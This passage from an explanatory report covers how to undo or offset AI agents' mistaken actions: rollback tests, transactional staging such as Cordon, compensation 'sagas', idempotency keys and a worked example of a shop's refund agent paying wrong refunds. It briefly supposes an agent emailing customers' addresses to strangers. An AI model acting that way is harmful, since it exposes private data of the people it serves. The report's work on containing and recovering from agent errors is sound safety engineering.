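Their own tests, which were small and used made-up files, showed that undoing an agent's changes can also delete work people did afterwards. In all eight cases where a colleague edited a file after the agent had, restoring the saved copy removed the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake. A more selective method, which compared the saved copy with both sets of changes, kept the colleague's work when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table that the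 agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that checked only for that would have missed the lost row.

Another approach is to keep an agent's changes provisional until something has checked them together. Chen and colleagues treat each task as a transaction, an idea from databases in which a group of changes either all take effect or none do. Cordon works in three stages:

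1. The agent changes a private copy of the files, and its outgoing actions, such as messages, wait in an outbox.
2. The software checks the whole task, including which information went into each message.
3. If the task passes, the software makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both.

In 15 trials where an agent had made bad changes, discarding them left no differences in the files, and the task could continue to its next step every time. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences, and the task could never continue, partly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. A more thorough clean-up with Git worked in 12 of the 15 trials but failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

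Cordon also stopped harmful effects in all 45 risky tasks, compared with 14 for existing kinds of safeguard. The researchers built these tasks around the risks that Cordon is designed to detect, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. When a person approved every task, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The system can't protect against tools whose effects it can't observe, and it can't take back a message after releasing it.

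Other designs also delay actions that can't be undone. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool saves what it will need to undo an action before carrying it out, for example by copying a database before deleting it. Emails and payments can't be undone, so the software delays them until agents with earlier claims on the work have finished. *MemTX* (2026) gives the example of a refund, which it blocks until the agent has formally committed its conclusion that the customer is entitled to it. This prevents payments based on unfinished work, but an agent can still commit a wrong conclusion.

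### Repairing effects outside the system

Restoring the shop's records doesn't bring back money or unsend a letter. When PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, was still charging them.

Suppose the invented shop stops its agent after an hour and ten minutes of misreading. By then the agent has paid 700 refunds, 210 of them wrong. If the shop restores its order database to the moment before the misreading, it erases the record of all 700 payments, but the customers keep the money. An agent that restarts with the corrected rule will find 490 valid claims that look unpaid and pay them again. That would cost $39,200, more than twice what the misreading cost.

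Wang and colleagues warn that restored agents can repeat payments in this way. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the payment company recognise a repeat and ignore it. But an agent rewrites its request each time, so a key based on the wording may not match. The shop should instead build the key from the order and item numbers, and compare its restored database with the payment company's records before restarting the agent.

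An agent can make the same mistake without any restoration. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may assume the payment failed and try again. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents for this by deliberately dropping confirmations and checking what happened in the external systems. The shop can do the same with its test payment account.

Compensation means taking a new action to offset one that the system can't reverse, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. Database researchers described the method in 1987, calling it a "saga", for long jobs made up of smaller transactions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. Its software logs every action and pairs it with one that cancels it. After a failure, the software tries again, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, it cancels the completed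 actions in reverse order.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking was set up to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. With the recovery software, it succeeded in two of three runs using Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of three using GPT-5.4, a stronger model. An ordinary agent failed every time with either model. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that a list of cancelling actions doesn't guarantee recovery.

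The software also assumes that an action has no side effects if it can't find a way to cancel that action. At the refund desk, it might cancel a replacement kettle but do nothing about the email promising it to the customer, because no tool can cancel an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends naming an offsetting action in advance whenever a policy permits an action with outside effects, and requiring explicit permission if none exists.

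Recovery needs its own limits. Perera and colleagues also tested SagaLLM, an earlier system that uses a language model to plan its compensations, though they had to repair its code first. In one run without limits, it performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it gave up.

The shop would have to write to the customers who received its 210 wrong refunds and ask for the money back. If a quarter of them pay, it recovers $4,200 of the $16,800. At ten minutes of staff time each, the work costs $1,050, so the shop gains $3,150 but annoys some customers who did nothing wrong. Refunds under $20 aren't worth chasing, because each request costs $5 in staff time and only one in four succeeds.

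Some harm can't be offset by any later action. If the agent emailed customers' addresses to strangers, the shop could ask the recipients to delete them, but it couldn't make anyone forget what they had read. To find and warn the affected customers, the shop would need a record of every message the agent sent and who received it, stored where the agent can't access it.
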